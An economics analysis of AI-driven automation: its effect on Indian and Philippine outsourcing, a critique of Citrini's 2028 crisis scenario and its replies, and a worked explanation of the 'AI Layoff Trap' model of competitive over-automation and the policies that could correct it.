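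TCS's chief executive, K Krithivasan, says new work has so far made up for the revenue lost to AI. The company's figures roughly support him. TCS's AI revenue reached an annualised $3.1 billion in the September quarter, about a tenth of its total revenue, up from $1.5 billion a year earlier. Total revenue at India's four largest IT firms was growing by 1 to 3% a year in the spring. If TCS stayed within that range, its revenue from other work must have fallen by at least 2%. Some of this apparent shift to AI may be relabelling, since each firm decides what counts as AI revenue.

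As in consulting, much of the new work may not last. ANI describes most AI projects as short-term, so a firm might have to win several in a row to replace a five-year maintenance contract.

Larger contracts can be a misleading sign of growth, because a client may have combined several smaller contracts at a lower total price. Suppose a bank pays five suppliers $20 million a year each, then gives all the work to one of them for $75 million a year. The winner's contract is almost four times the size of its old one, but the industry's revenue falls by $25 million a year. Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026) reports that large contracts were supporting the total value of new deals while AI-led price pressure and weak spending squeezed smaller projects.

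Some firms are growing quickly. Persistent's revenue rose 16% in the quarter to June. Revenue at Coforge, another mid-sized firm, rose by a third, though acquisitions probably account for some of that increase. Kalra says AI helps Persistent win larger deals because clients now care less about the size of a supplier's workforce. But if Persistent wins the work from TCS and does it with fewer people, employment in India still falls.

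### Wages lost in one country, savings made in another

Suppose an American company pays an Indian firm $300,000 a year for a team of five engineers. With AI, three engineers can do the work, and the client negotiates a 25% discount. The vendor spends $45,000 on each engineer, mostly on pay, and buys the AI from an American company:

| | Before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's bill | $300,000 | $225,000 | −$75,000 |
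| Engineers' pay and other costs in India | $225,000 | $135,000 | −$90,000 |
| Payment to the American AI company | $0 | $15,000 | +$15,000 |
| Indian firm's profit | $75,000 | $75,000 | $0 |

India loses $90,000 of income, nearly all of it wages. The United States gains the same amount, $75,000 for the client and $15,000 for the AI company. US data alone would show higher profits and no lost jobs. The US government can tax those profits and India's can't, but the US government has no duty to support the two engineers in Bengaluru.

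When a client takes work back from an outsourcing firm, the jobs can stay in India. Many multinationals run their own offices there, and Nasscom counted more than 1,700 in the 2024 financial year, with about 1.9 million employees. If a bank ends its contract with Wipro and gives the work to its own staff in Hyderabad, Wipro loses revenue, but most of the wages are still paid in India.

A large loss of contracts would affect the currency first. An outsourcing firm in Manila receives dollars from its clients and sells many of them for pesos to pay its staff and rent. If such firms earn fewer dollars, they buy fewer pesos, and the peso weakens unless the central bank sells dollars to support it. Imported fuel and food then cost more for everybody. India is exposed in the same way, because its service exports help pay for its oil imports. Citrini's scenario includes a sharp fall in the rupee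 for this reason.

A weaker currency would also save some of the jobs, though agents' pay would buy fewer imported goods. If the peso fell by 10% and wages in pesos stayed the same, an agent who cost $12 an hour would cost $10.80. In the support example, a human-only contact would then cost $2.16 and one using AI at 99 cents would cost about $2.06. The client's saving from using AI would fall from 21 cents to about 10.

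Housing markets would weaken mainly in a few cities. Outsourcing firms rent a large share of the modern offices in Metro Manila, and their staff rent or buy homes nearby. Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Pune depend on IT workers in much the same way. A hiring freeze alone might hurt landlords, since new recruits are the ones looking for rooms. Layoffs would do more damage, because experienced staff often have mortgages. Developers would then build less, and construction workers would lose jobs too.

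When outsourcing workers lose pay, local shops, drivers and restaurants lose customers as well. Suppose households cut their spending by 80 cents for each dollar of pay they lose, and 30% of that spending would have gone on imports. Local businesses and their staff then lose 56 cents, and they cut their own spending in turn. If every round follows the same pattern, local people lose another $1.27 in total for each dollar of lost outsourcing pay. This is an upper estimate, because some people will find other work and the central bank can cut interest rates.

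The Philippines has more to lose than India relative to its size. Its outsourcing revenue equals about 8% of GDP and exceeds the money that Filipinos working abroad send home through banks. Much of the work is customer support. If the industry lost a quarter of its sales, the direct loss would be $10 billion a year, or about 2% of GDP, though foreign owners would bear some of it through lower profits. India's whole technology industry is about as large relative to its economy, but it sells a wider range of services and has many customers at home.

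At the end of 2025, the Philippine outsourcing industry was still growing by about 5% a year and had added roughly 80,000 jobs in the previous twelve months. But its official target is $59 billion of revenue and 2.5 million jobs by 2028, which would require revenue to grow by 14% a year. If growth stays at 5%, revenue will fall about $13 billion short.

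## The Citrini scenario of falling wages and falling spending

When call-centre agents in Manila lose their jobs, the shops near their offices lose customers. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini, 2026) imagines this happening across the United States as programmers, managers and consultants lose their jobs. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm run by James van Geelen, developed the essay with Alap Shah, a Florida-based AI entrepreneur and investor (eFinancialCareers, *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*). They published it on 22 February 2026 as a memo dated June 2028.

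The authors call the essay "a scenario, not a prediction" and say they are certain that parts of it won't happen. They wanted investors to consider a risk that few had examined. In the scenario, AI does everything its makers promised and the economy suffers as a result, whereas pessimists usually worry that AI will disappoint the people who paid for it.

### Two years to 10% unemployment

The scenario starts with software companies. A large client threatens to build its own program with AI and gets a 30% discount on its renewal. Other clients use AI to cut staff and cancel the software licenses those people used. The software companies respond by cutting their own staff and spending the savings on AI, and soon every employer with many office workers is doing the same. Laid-off professionals take lower-paid jobs and spend less. Companies that sell to households then lose sales, so they buy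 more AI to protect their profit margins. Citrini calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

Households also have their own AI agents, which compare prices and cancel unused subscriptions. Travel sites, insurers, estate agents and card companies lose the money they made from customers who didn't shop around.

| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | The first AI layoffs raise profits and share prices |
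| October 2026 | The S&P 500 share index peaks near 8,000, and job openings fall below 5.5 million |
| Spring 2027 | The United States is in recession |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New weekly claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000, and software companies start defaulting on loans |
| November 2027 | Markets crash as the losses reach life insurers |
| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak |

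### The Monday after

The essay came out on a Sunday, and the next day American Express fell 7.2%, DoorDash 6.6% and Mastercard 5.8%, while the S&P 500 fell only 1%, according to a commenter in a forum discussion of *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The essay names all three companies as victims of AI, so it probably moved their prices. IBM also fell sharply, but the essay doesn't mention it, so other news presumably contributed to the sell-off. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) reports that Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American housing before 2008, shared the essay with the comment "And you think I'm bearish."

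The Citrini scenario quickly drew replies. Frank Flight wrote *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) for Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Aswath Damodaran, the finance professor who calculated how much revenue AI companies need, wrote another reply. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Moody's published milder scenarios.

### How fast companies would cut staff

In Citrini's scenario, the companies most threatened by AI adopt it fastest. Kodak and Blockbuster resisted new technology and declined slowly, but a software company whose shares have halved can't delay adopting AI, because its board wants lower costs now.

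Flight thinks adoption will be much slower. In February 2026 American unemployment was 4.28%, and job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier. Data from the St. Louis Fed showed little change in the share of people who used AI for work every day. He argues that new technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain.

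The survey counts people, though, so a programmer who went from asking a chatbot two questions a day to running ten agents still counts as one daily user. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth suggests that some customers were using AI far more. The job postings are better evidence for Flight, because they measure demand for the people Citrini expects AI to replace first.

Flight also argues that replacing office workers would take so much computing power that its price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. In Citrini's essay, an AI agent does the work of a $180,000-a-year product manager for $200 a month, so the agent's price would have to rise 75-fold before the human was cheaper. But the $200 covers only the AI, and the total cost would be higher.

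In *The AI Disruption*, Damodaran (2026) calls the scenario possible but not quite plausible. He says that AI products still have faults and that people cling to old tools even when they claim to want new ones. He also expects regulation to slow AI down in banking and law. For example, when one company buys another, its board often pays a bank to declare the price fair, mainly as protection against lawsuits. Damodaran doubts that a court would accept such an opinion from a bot, even if the bot did better work.

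If he is wrong and AI displaces workers quickly in many industries, he expects, as Citrini does, that the net effect on the economy would be negative, at least in the near term. He thinks many office jobs are vulnerable because employers have made them so rule-bound. He also criticizes Citrini for never saying how likely its scenario is. The likelihood matters to investors, who might buy protection against an unlikely disaster but would have to rethink everything if the disaster were likely.

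### Where the professionals go

One character in the essay is a product manager at Salesforce who earns $180,000. She loses her job, searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, which is 25% of her old salary. Citrini adds that if enough people did the same, they would push down the pay of existing drivers, and that self-driving cars would later take those jobs too.

The usual objection is that new technology creates new jobs. Flight points out that in 1930 Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour working week. Keynes was roughly right about productivity, but people chose to buy more instead of working much less. Citrini had already raised this objection in the essay and called it the most convincing one. Cash machines, for example, made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers for the next twenty years. Citrini answers that all those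 new jobs needed a human, whereas AI keeps improving at the work displaced people would move to. In the scenario, AI creates some jobs but eliminates dozens for each one, and the new jobs pay much less.

That answer is a serious one for office work, and it fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework. It is less convincing for nursing, construction and the skilled trades, where openings stay fairly stable even in the scenario. A product manager can't become a nurse in six months, but many people could retrain over several years, so the damage depends heavily on how fast the change happens, as Damodaran says.

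### From lost jobs to lost sales

Citrini estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending, on things like holidays and restaurant meals, by 3 to 4%. That is hard to reconcile with the essay's other figures, in which white-collar workers hold half of all jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary spending. If 2% of them lost their jobs and stopped all their discretionary spending, the total would fall by only about 1.5%.

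The estimate can work if nearly all the lost jobs belong to the top 10% of earners, who account for half of consumer spending in the essay. A 2% cut in white-collar jobs is 1% of all jobs, or a tenth of the jobs in that top group. If the people who lose those jobs cut their spending by 60 to 80%, total consumer spending falls by 3 to 4%. But AI has so far mostly threatened people with much lower pay, such as support agents and freelance translators. Many top earners also own shares, and in the scenario share prices are still rising in the autumn of 2026.

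Fear of layoffs is a more realistic explanation for the fall in spending. In the scenario, professionals who still have jobs start saving more in early 2027 because they think they might lose theirs next. They far outnumber unemployed professionals, so total spending would fall noticeably even if each of them cut back only a little. Spending could also recover quickly if the layoffs stopped.

In the scenario, high earners who lose their jobs keep spending from their savings for two or three quarters, so the official data look healthy until the problem is well established.

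### Ghost GDP

"Ghost GDP" is Citrini's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the household economy. In the essay, a cluster of chips in North Dakota produces what 10,000 office workers in Manhattan used to produce. GDP looks fine, but the chips don't spend money in restaurants as the workers did. The "dark output" that SemiAnalysis describes is the opposite, work that benefits people but is missing from the accounts.

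The people who own the machines, however, can spend the income from them, invest it or pay tax with it. Ghost GDP makes more sense as a description of income that moves from people who spend most of it to people who save much of it. It can't literally be output that nobody receives, because every dollar of GDP is income for somebody.

Flight objects that Citrini's story breaks a rule of accounting. GDP equals consumption plus investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If GDP rises, at least one kind of demand must have risen too, so output can't boom while total demand collapses.

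The rule is correct, but it is compatible with Citrini's recession because productivity can rise while GDP falls. If output per hour rises by 5% and people work 8% fewer hours, total output falls by about 3%. In the scenario, inflation-adjusted GDP falls from early 2027. Flight's objection applies better to Citrini's claim that in 2028 "the output is still there" but bypasses households.

That is unlikely on Citrini's own numbers. In the scenario, the labour share falls from 56% of GDP in 2024 to 46% in 2028. In an economy of $32.5 trillion, that moves $3.25 trillion a year from workers to owners. If workers spend 80 cents of each dollar and shareholders 30, as in the paralegal example, household spending falls by about $1.6 trillion. The largest cloud companies in the scenario spend $600 billion to $800 billion a year on data centres, but Flight puts AI investment at $650 billion in 2026,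 so the increase would be at most $150 billion. Some of that money would go to chipmakers in Taiwan. Unless other investment, exports or government spending filled the gap, output would have to fall.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a historical case that partly supports Citrini. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, which the economist Robert Allen named the "Engels' pause". So workers can miss out on growth for decades. But Britain's economy kept growing throughout, so stagnant wages don't have to cause a collapse in demand.

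### What households get back

Much of the money that companies lose in the scenario stays with their customers. The commission for a home buyer's agent falls from at least 2.5% of the price to less than 1%, a saving of at least $7,500 on a $500,000 house. Insurers lose the 15 to 20% of premiums they had earned from customers who renewed out of habit. Citrini describes the damage to businesses in detail but hardly mentions what households could do with the savings. The thesis depends on how much of this "friction" AI can remove from daily life (Fortune, 2026), and so does the size of the savings.

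Flight argues that savings from AI return to the economy as lower prices or as profits, which companies can invest or pay out and governments can tax. Citrini answers that the gains go almost entirely to the owners of computing power. That may be true of profits, but it doesn't address lower prices.

Lower prices help people less if they are in debt. A family with a $4,000 monthly mortgage payment still owes $4,000 when groceries get cheaper. In the forum discussion of *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, one commenter argued that people with a few years of savings would live very comfortably as prices fell. Others replied that many people have no savings, and that a general fall in prices could cause loan defaults across the economy.

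Falling sales should also discourage companies from investing, including in AI. Citrini anticipates this objection and answers that companies pay for AI with money they used to spend on wages, so their AI budgets can grow while their total costs shrink. This is plausible for a retailer that replaces its support desk with an AI subscription, but less plausible for the company building the data centre, which needs investors who expect many years of sales.

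### Loans and mortgages

In Citrini's scenario, lower pay turns into a financial crisis partly through private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. By Citrini's account, private credit grew from less than $1 trillion in 2015 to more than $2.5 trillion in 2026, and much of it went to software companies. Citrini's main example is Zendesk, which sells customer-service software. Investors bought Zendesk for $10.2 billion in 2022, using a $5 billion loan, on the assumption that its clients would keep renewing. In the scenario, AI agents have replaced much of what Zendesk sells by September 2027. Zendesk breaks the terms of its loan, which is then worth 58 cents on the dollar.

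Losses on software loans alone would be manageable. Citrini says large private lenders report software exposure of 7 to 13% of assets. If the higher figure held for the whole $2.5 trillion, and every software loan lost as much as Zendesk's, lenders would lose about $137 billion, or 0.4% of American GDP. Citrini agrees that the financial system should have survived this. In the scenario it doesn't, because the lenders also own life insurers and have put people's retirement savings into the same loans. When regulators tell the insurers to hold more capital, the insurers have to raise money or sell assets while markets are already falling.

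Mortgages are a much bigger market, at $13 trillion. The borrowers in the scenario had excellent credit records and paid 20% of the price up front, so the loans were sound when banks made them, but the borrowers' pay later fell. By June 2028, house prices are down 11% in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin.

A fall of 11% in house prices isn't enough to cause large losses for lenders. Someone who borrowed $800,000 to buy a $1 million house could still sell it for $890,000 and repay the loan. Lenders would start to lose money if prices fell by about 20%, or if there were hardly any buyers. Citrini acknowledges that defaults in its scenario are still far below 2008 levels in June 2028, and is more worried about where they are heading. If the mortgage market failed, Citrini would expect shares to fall by 57% from their peak, as they did in the financial crisis. Flight doesn't discuss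 private credit or mortgages, and Damodaran mentions credit losses only in passing, so this part of the scenario has had less scrutiny than the rest.

### Why nobody stops it

The Federal Reserve would normally respond to a recession by cutting interest rates and buying bonds. Citrini says this could calm financial markets but wouldn't bring the jobs back, because cheap loans don't make a product manager more useful than a $200 AI agent. Cheap loans could still create jobs elsewhere, such as in home construction.

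The government could also send money directly to households, as it did during the pandemic. This would support spending regardless of what caused the job losses. In the scenario, politicians consider two such plans, one funded partly by a tax on AI computing. But the parties can't agree, and tax receipts are 12% below forecast because the government relies heavily on taxing wages. Existing unemployment benefits don't solve the problem either, since they are designed for people who will soon find similar work.

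Flight expects democratic governments to act before things get that bad. The government could probably find the money, since replacing half of the $3.25 trillion that workers lose would cost about 5% of GDP a year, and Citrini itself says that the government ran deficits of 15% during the pandemic. Unlike the pandemic deficits, these payments might have to continue for decades. The government would eventually need to tax the owners' higher profits to pay for them, and the owners would resist.

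This part of the scenario is a forecast about politics. One commenter in the forum discussion wrote that even if the government had a 95% chance of getting it right, investors would still face a 5% chance that it didn't. That is a reasonable defence of writing the scenario, but it doesn't make the outcome likely.

### The claims for 2026

By early December, events had tested some of Citrini's claims about business software and office hiring. The most specific was that ServiceNow's October results would show growth in the value of new contracts slowing from 23% to 14%, and that its shares would fall by 18%. Growth in contracted revenue slowed by only about two percentage points, though this measure includes existing contracts as well as new ones. The shares still fell by 27%.

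The imagined 30% discount on a software renewal also resembles the price cuts that clients were actually demanding from Indian IT firms, though that is a different market.

Citrini's scenario put the S&P 500 close to 8,000 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq above 30,000 by October. These numbers are a poor test of the theory, because people who expect AI to make everyone richer would also predict a rising market. The split between winners and losers is a better test, and the scenario did fairly well on it. Investors paid a very high price for Anthropic in the same month that ServiceNow's shares slumped. But Accenture's shares had recovered strongly by early October, which doesn't fit the idea that AI steadily destroys consulting.

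The claims about jobs look worse. Citrini imagined fewer than 5.5 million job openings in October, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each opening. That implies around 9.4 million unemployed, or roughly 5.5% of the American labour force, compared with 4.28% in February. It also imagined job postings in software, finance and consulting falling sharply by the end of the year. Hiring in the industries examined so far doesn't suggest a slump of that size. American legal services, Accenture and the American companies that spent most on AI had all been adding staff. Freelance work came closest to the scenario, as postings on Upwork fell steeply.

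## A model in which competing firms automate too much

In the Citrini scenario, companies keep replacing people with AI even as the layoffs reduce their own sales. It isn't obvious why managers would continue when they can see sales falling. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), dated eight days after Citrini's essay, offers an explanation in a formal model. In the model, firms that foresee everything still automate more than is best for their own profits, because most of the sales lost through each firm's layoffs would have gone to its rivals. The mathematics is sound and simple. How much the result matters for legal work or customer support depends on assumptions about who buys what, several of which are doubtful.

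### Seven firms and 35 cents

The model has N identical firms in one industry, and people do all the work at first. Each firm then chooses α, the fraction of its tasks to hand over to AI, and lays off one person for each task it automates. The values below come from the paper's illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing firms | 7 |
| w | Wage for one task | $1 |
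| c | Cost of AI for one task | $0.30 |
| s = w − c | Saving from automating a task | $0.70 |
| k | Integration friction | 1 |
| λ | Share of workers' income that they spend on the industry's products | 0.5 |
| η | Income replacement | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Sales the industry loses per automated task | $0.35 |

For every $1 a displaced worker earned, a new job or benefits replace 30 cents, and the worker loses the other 70. Workers spend half of their income on what the industry sells, so the industry's sales fall by 35 cents.

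Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Integrating the next task costs kα, where α is the share of tasks AI already does. If k = 1, this cost starts at zero, reaches 50 cents when AI does half of the tasks, and rises to $1 at the end.

Each firm produces the same amount whether people or AI do the work, and all of it sells at one market price. Every firm therefore collects an equal share of what customers spend. When a firm automates a task, the industry loses ℓ, or 35 cents, but the firm itself loses only ℓ/N, or 5 cents. It keeps automating until the saving no longer covers its own lost sales and the integration cost:

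s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k = (0.70 − 0.05)/1 = 65%

If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole 35 cents:

s − ℓ − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ)/k = (0.70 − 0.35)/1 = 35%

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, or 30 percentage points.

Knowing all this doesn't help a single firm. Suppose each of the seven starts with a wage bill of $100 million. The table shows how one firm's yearly profit changes from its level before AI:

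| | Rivals automate 35% | Rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +$6.1 million | −$2.9 million |
| This firm automates 65% | +$10.6 million | +$1.6 million |

Automating 65% earns the firm $4.5 million more whatever its rivals do. All seven therefore do so, and each ends up with $1.6 million instead of $6.1 million. Workers' income falls to 54.5% of its original level instead of 75.5%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that too much automation harms owners as well as workers. That is true compared with the joint optimum, but the owners in this example are still slightly better off than before AI.

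Competition pushes automation further above the joint optimum. A monopolist bears all the lost sales, so it stops at that optimum, 35%. Two firms would automate 52.5% each, and with a very large number of firms the share would approach 70%, twice the optimum. Adding one competitor to a monopoly therefore produces half of the maximum excess.

### What each policy does to the decision

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies by asking whether each one changes the firm's calculation for the next task. The table applies their formulas to the same seven firms, with policy sizes chosen for illustration:

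| Policy | Competing firms automate | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises income replacement to 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| 40% tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Four of the seven firms agree to hold back | 50% (members), 65% (others) | 35% |
| Automation tax of 30 cents per task | 35% | 35% |

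Retraining narrows the gap between how much firms automate and the joint optimum. It helps displaced workers earn more and therefore spend more, so each layoff reduces sales by less. Firms automate slightly more than before, but the joint optimum rises by more. Wage insurance and other payments that only displaced workers receive have a similar effect.

If displaced workers recovered their full wages, the gap would disappear. If they moved to better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1 and firms would automate too little. At η = 1.2, each automated task adds 10 cents to the industry's sales, but the firm that automates it gets less than two cents. Competing firms then automate 71% of tasks, when 80% would be best for them all, and the right policy is to subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that building data centres and power plants for AI creates some jobs that could pay more than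 the lost ones. They still think η is below 1 in most economies, because people who lost jobs in the past usually had large, lasting falls in pay.

Universal basic income gives everyone the same payment, whether or not they have lost a job. It raises every firm's sales by an amount that doesn't depend on how much the firm automates, so the saving from automating the next task doesn't change. It also gives displaced people something to live on, which is the main reason people propose it. If higher sales attract new firms to the industry, N rises and the gap widens a little.

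A profit tax takes the same share of the firm's profit at every level of automation. With a 40% tax, automating more earns the firm an extra $2.7 million instead of $4.5 million, so it is still the more profitable choice. Real profit taxes are less neutral. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) cites evidence that the American tax system favours automation because tax rates vary by type of capital. Removing that tax preference would change firms' decisions, even though raising the overall rate would not.

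When workers own part of every firm, some of the money saved on wages comes back as sales when they spend their share of the profits, but those sales are spread across all seven firms. Even if workers received all of the profits, automation would fall only to 61%. Firms also have no reason to start sharing profits voluntarily, since a firm that gives its workers an extra dollar gets back about seven cents in sales.

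Bargaining between a firm and its own staff leaves out the owners of rival firms, who bear most of the lost sales. An agreement among all seven firms would solve the problem, but each firm would earn more by breaking it. Rivals can't easily observe how much work a firm has automated, and they can't undo the automation once they find out. Competition authorities might also object, since the firms would be agreeing on the level of automation a cartel would choose.

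Severance pay is more promising than the paper's conclusion about bargaining suggests. The model's formulas imply that automation would fall to 35% if the law required firms to pay about 32 cents in severance for each dollar of wages they cut. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would still consider that too much, because owners who had to pay severance would jointly prefer to automate even less. Beraja and Zorzi mention mandatory severance as a possible alternative to taxing automation.

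### The automation tax

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a Pigouvian tax, which is a charge equal to the harm a decision does to others. In this model, the harm is the sales that a firm's automation takes from its rivals. The right rate is ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is 30 cents per task here and doubles the effective price of AI. If the revenue paid for good retraining, displaced workers would replace more of their lost income, and the tax could shrink over time.

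Owners benefit from the tax only if they get the money back. Each firm in the example would pay $10.5 million a year, which is more than the $6.1 million it gains from automating the ideal amount. With a full rebate, the firm keeps the $6.1 million. If displaced workers get the money instead, part of it returns to the firms as sales, but owners earn slightly less than they would with no tax. A government that wanted to compensate workers could therefore expect opposition from the firms the tax is meant to help.

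Governments would also need a way to measure automation in order to tax it. An excise on driverless taxis is simple, but an AI agent that does a fifth of the work of ten paralegals doesn't replace any identifiable person. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could use payroll and purchasing records. They also warn that one country's tax could push automation abroad, which is a particular problem for outsourced services. An American tax that didn't cover imports would not apply to an Indian firm that automates work for an American client.

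By the same formulas, a subsidy of 30 cents for every task that a person still does would give firms the same incentive as the tax. A firm that automates a task would lose the subsidy, so its saving would fall from 70 cents to 40. The paper's claim that only an automation tax can correct the problem is therefore too strong. The subsidy would be simpler because governments already know how many people firms employ and what they earn, but it would cost about $19.5 million a year for each firm in the example.

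### Wages, new firms and more productive AI

In the basic model, wages stay fixed however many people lose their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a version in which wages fall as automation spreads. In their example, wages would halve if firms automated everything. Firms then automate 44% of tasks, although 26% would be best for them jointly. Cheaper labour discourages automation, as critics would expect, but this requires a 22% wage cut for everyone who still has a job, and firms still automate 18 percentage points too much.

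Free entry and exit don't eliminate the excess automation either. Falling profits can drive some firms out of the industry, but unless only one firm is left, each survivor still bears only part of the loss in sales that its automation causes. In one version of the model without integration friction, no new firms enter, because one more entrant would make it worthwhile for every firm to automate, and profits would then collapse, leaving the entrant unable to recover its starting costs.

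More productive AI makes the gap larger. If AI produced 10% more output per task than a person, each of the seven firms would automate about 78% of its tasks, assuming that customers outside the industry spend ten times one firm's wage bill. The joint optimum would still be 35%. Each firm hopes to gain market share by producing more, but its rivals do the same, so market shares stay equal and the price falls by as much as output rises.

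These extensions answer the objection that falling wages or normal competition would solve the problem. The result about productivity is weaker, because the model fixes the price elasticity of demand at 1. If demand for legal help or software were more elastic, owners acting together would also want more automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their dollar measure understates what people gain when each dollar buys more.

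### Where the lost sales go

In the basic model, firms always produce the same amount, and the price falls until customers buy it all. If outside customers again spend ten times one firm's wage bill, the price falls by about 12% when firms automate 65% of tasks, compared with 6% at the joint optimum.

This makes the model much less like a recession than it first appears. In a recession, firms that can't sell their goods cut production and lay off more people, who then spend less, so sales fall again. In the model, each layoff reduces sales only once, and the process stops at 65%. The model explains why firms might begin the layoffs in Citrini's scenario, but it doesn't produce the self-reinforcing collapse.

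The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that Citrini overlooked the most basic brake in economics, which is that when supply rises, the price falls and people buy more. His objection also applies to the basic model here, because prices in it fall but customers can't buy more in total.

Lower prices also mean that somebody gains. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the excess automation a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that benefits nobody, but they count only wages and profits. When the industry loses 35 cents of sales, its customers pay 35 cents less for the same goods. Leaving out integration costs, an automated task has these effects:

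| | AI costs $0.30 | AI is free |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | −$0.70 | −$0.70 |
| Owners | +$0.35 | +$0.65 |
| Customers | +$0.35 | +$0.35 |
| Total | $0.00 | +$0.30 |

Leaving out customers can lead to strange advice. A government that gave wages and profits equal weight and ignored prices would ban free AI, because workers would lose five cents more than owners gained.

In the paper's own example, automation still produces no net gain when customers are included. The AI costs 30 cents and the displaced worker earns only 30 cents elsewhere, so the total is zero before integration costs and negative after them. If those 30 cents come from a new job, society has spent 30 cents on a machine and gained extra work worth the same amount. The waste comes from people who could be working and aren't, and it would exist even if every firm's profits were rising.

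### How much spending disappears

The most important number in the model may be λ, the share of their pay that workers spend on their own industry's products. A value of 0.5 is far too high for any one professional service. Paralegals don't spend half their pay on lawyers, and call-centre agents in Manila buy almost nothing from the American companies whose customers they help. If λ were 0.02, competing firms would automate 69.8% of tasks and the joint optimum would be 68.6%, a gap too small to notice.

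Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at one industry understates the problem, since laid-off paralegals also stop buying cars and restaurant meals. That's right, and it makes a high λ reasonable if the "industry" is the whole economy. But the basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry and that payments for AI never return to it, which is no longer reasonable when the industry is the whole economy.

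When the paper relaxes its assumption about owners and has them spend 30% of their profits on the industry's products, competing firms automate 63% of tasks instead of 65%. The effect is small because each firm still gets only a fraction of the spending funded by its own profits.

The model counts workers' spending on the industry's products, but not spending by the people who receive the firms' other payments. At 65% automation, each firm in the example pays AI companies $19.5 million a year and spends another $21.1 million on integration. Its sales have fallen by $22.8 million. If the recipients of those payments spent half of the money on the industry's products, as workers do, about $20 million would come back as sales. Much of the integration money would go to programmers and consultants, who spend their pay. But AI companies buy a lot of foreign-made chips, and some integration costs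 come from disruption that earns nobody an income.

AI profits may support very little consumption. Bayraktar (2026), in *The Demand Externality of Automation*, models households with different amounts of wealth. In this model, firms can automate too much if the people who lose income have few savings and a small group owns the AI, even when automation raises skilled workers' pay. A later version, *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), puts the increase in consumer spending at about 1.6 cents for each dollar of expected AI profit that investors build into asset prices. This figure measures spending from a rise in wealth rather than income, so it can't simply replace the owners' spending share in the seven-firm model. Bayraktar describes the inputs as a sensitivity test and says that data linking AI use to workers' incomes are still too thin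 to estimate the overall effect.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would look for excessive automation in industries where mass layoffs coincide with falling profits. Cheaper production should normally raise profits, so this combination would be hard to explain without something like their model. They expect the clearest cases in fragmented industries, and suggest examining customer support, software services and back offices. So far the evidence from professional services doesn't show this pattern. Large American law firms are earning record profits, the biggest Indian IT firms have kept their margins steady, and neither group has had layoffs on the scale the model describes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that such layoffs may never come, and they present their result as a weakness in how markets work rather than a diagnosis of the economy in 2026.

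### When AI costs almost nothing

The paper's argument is starkest when there is no integration friction (k = 0). Every task is then equally easy to automate, so each firm automates everything or nothing. Full automation changes owners' profit by s − ℓ per task, so they lose money only if the saving, s, is smaller than the lost sales, ℓ.

In the worked example, owners would lose from full automation only if AI cost more than 65 cents for each dollar of wages. At 30 cents, all seven firms automate everything and each gains 35 cents per task, which is also the best they could do together. The spending lost per automated task, ℓ, can never exceed the wage, because displaced workers can't cut their spending by more than they used to earn. As AI gets close to free, the saving per task, s, gets close to the full wage, so owners can't lose from full automation.

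This version of the trap therefore requires AI to be only slightly cheaper than people, as in the support example where AI saved a client in Bengaluru three cents per contact. Citrini's $200 product manager, by contrast, is much cheaper than a human one.

With friction, a fall in AI's price raises the competitive rate and the joint optimum equally, so the gap between them stays the same until one reaches 100%. If k were 0.4 and AI cost 10 cents, both rates would be 100%. Workers' income would fall to 30% of its original level, but no agreement among firms would help, because full automation would already be the firms' joint optimum. Workers and owners would still be in conflict over who gets the gains.

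### Central banks and the rest of the economy

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) puts a similar mechanism into a model of the whole economy, with investment, slow-moving wages and a central bank. Firms automate to cut costs and ignore the effect on each other's sales. In the paper's illustration, automation raises the share of income that goes to owners from 40% to 43% and would let the economy produce 10% more.

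In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the same technology can lower or raise output, depending on the central bank. If the bank keeps the real interest rate fixed, workers' lower spending leaves output about 7% below where it started, and their consumption falls by nearly 12%. If the bank instead keeps everyone employed, output eventually rises by 10%, and workers end up consuming about 4.5% more than before, even though their share of income is smaller. Fornaro and Wolf are not predicting a slump.

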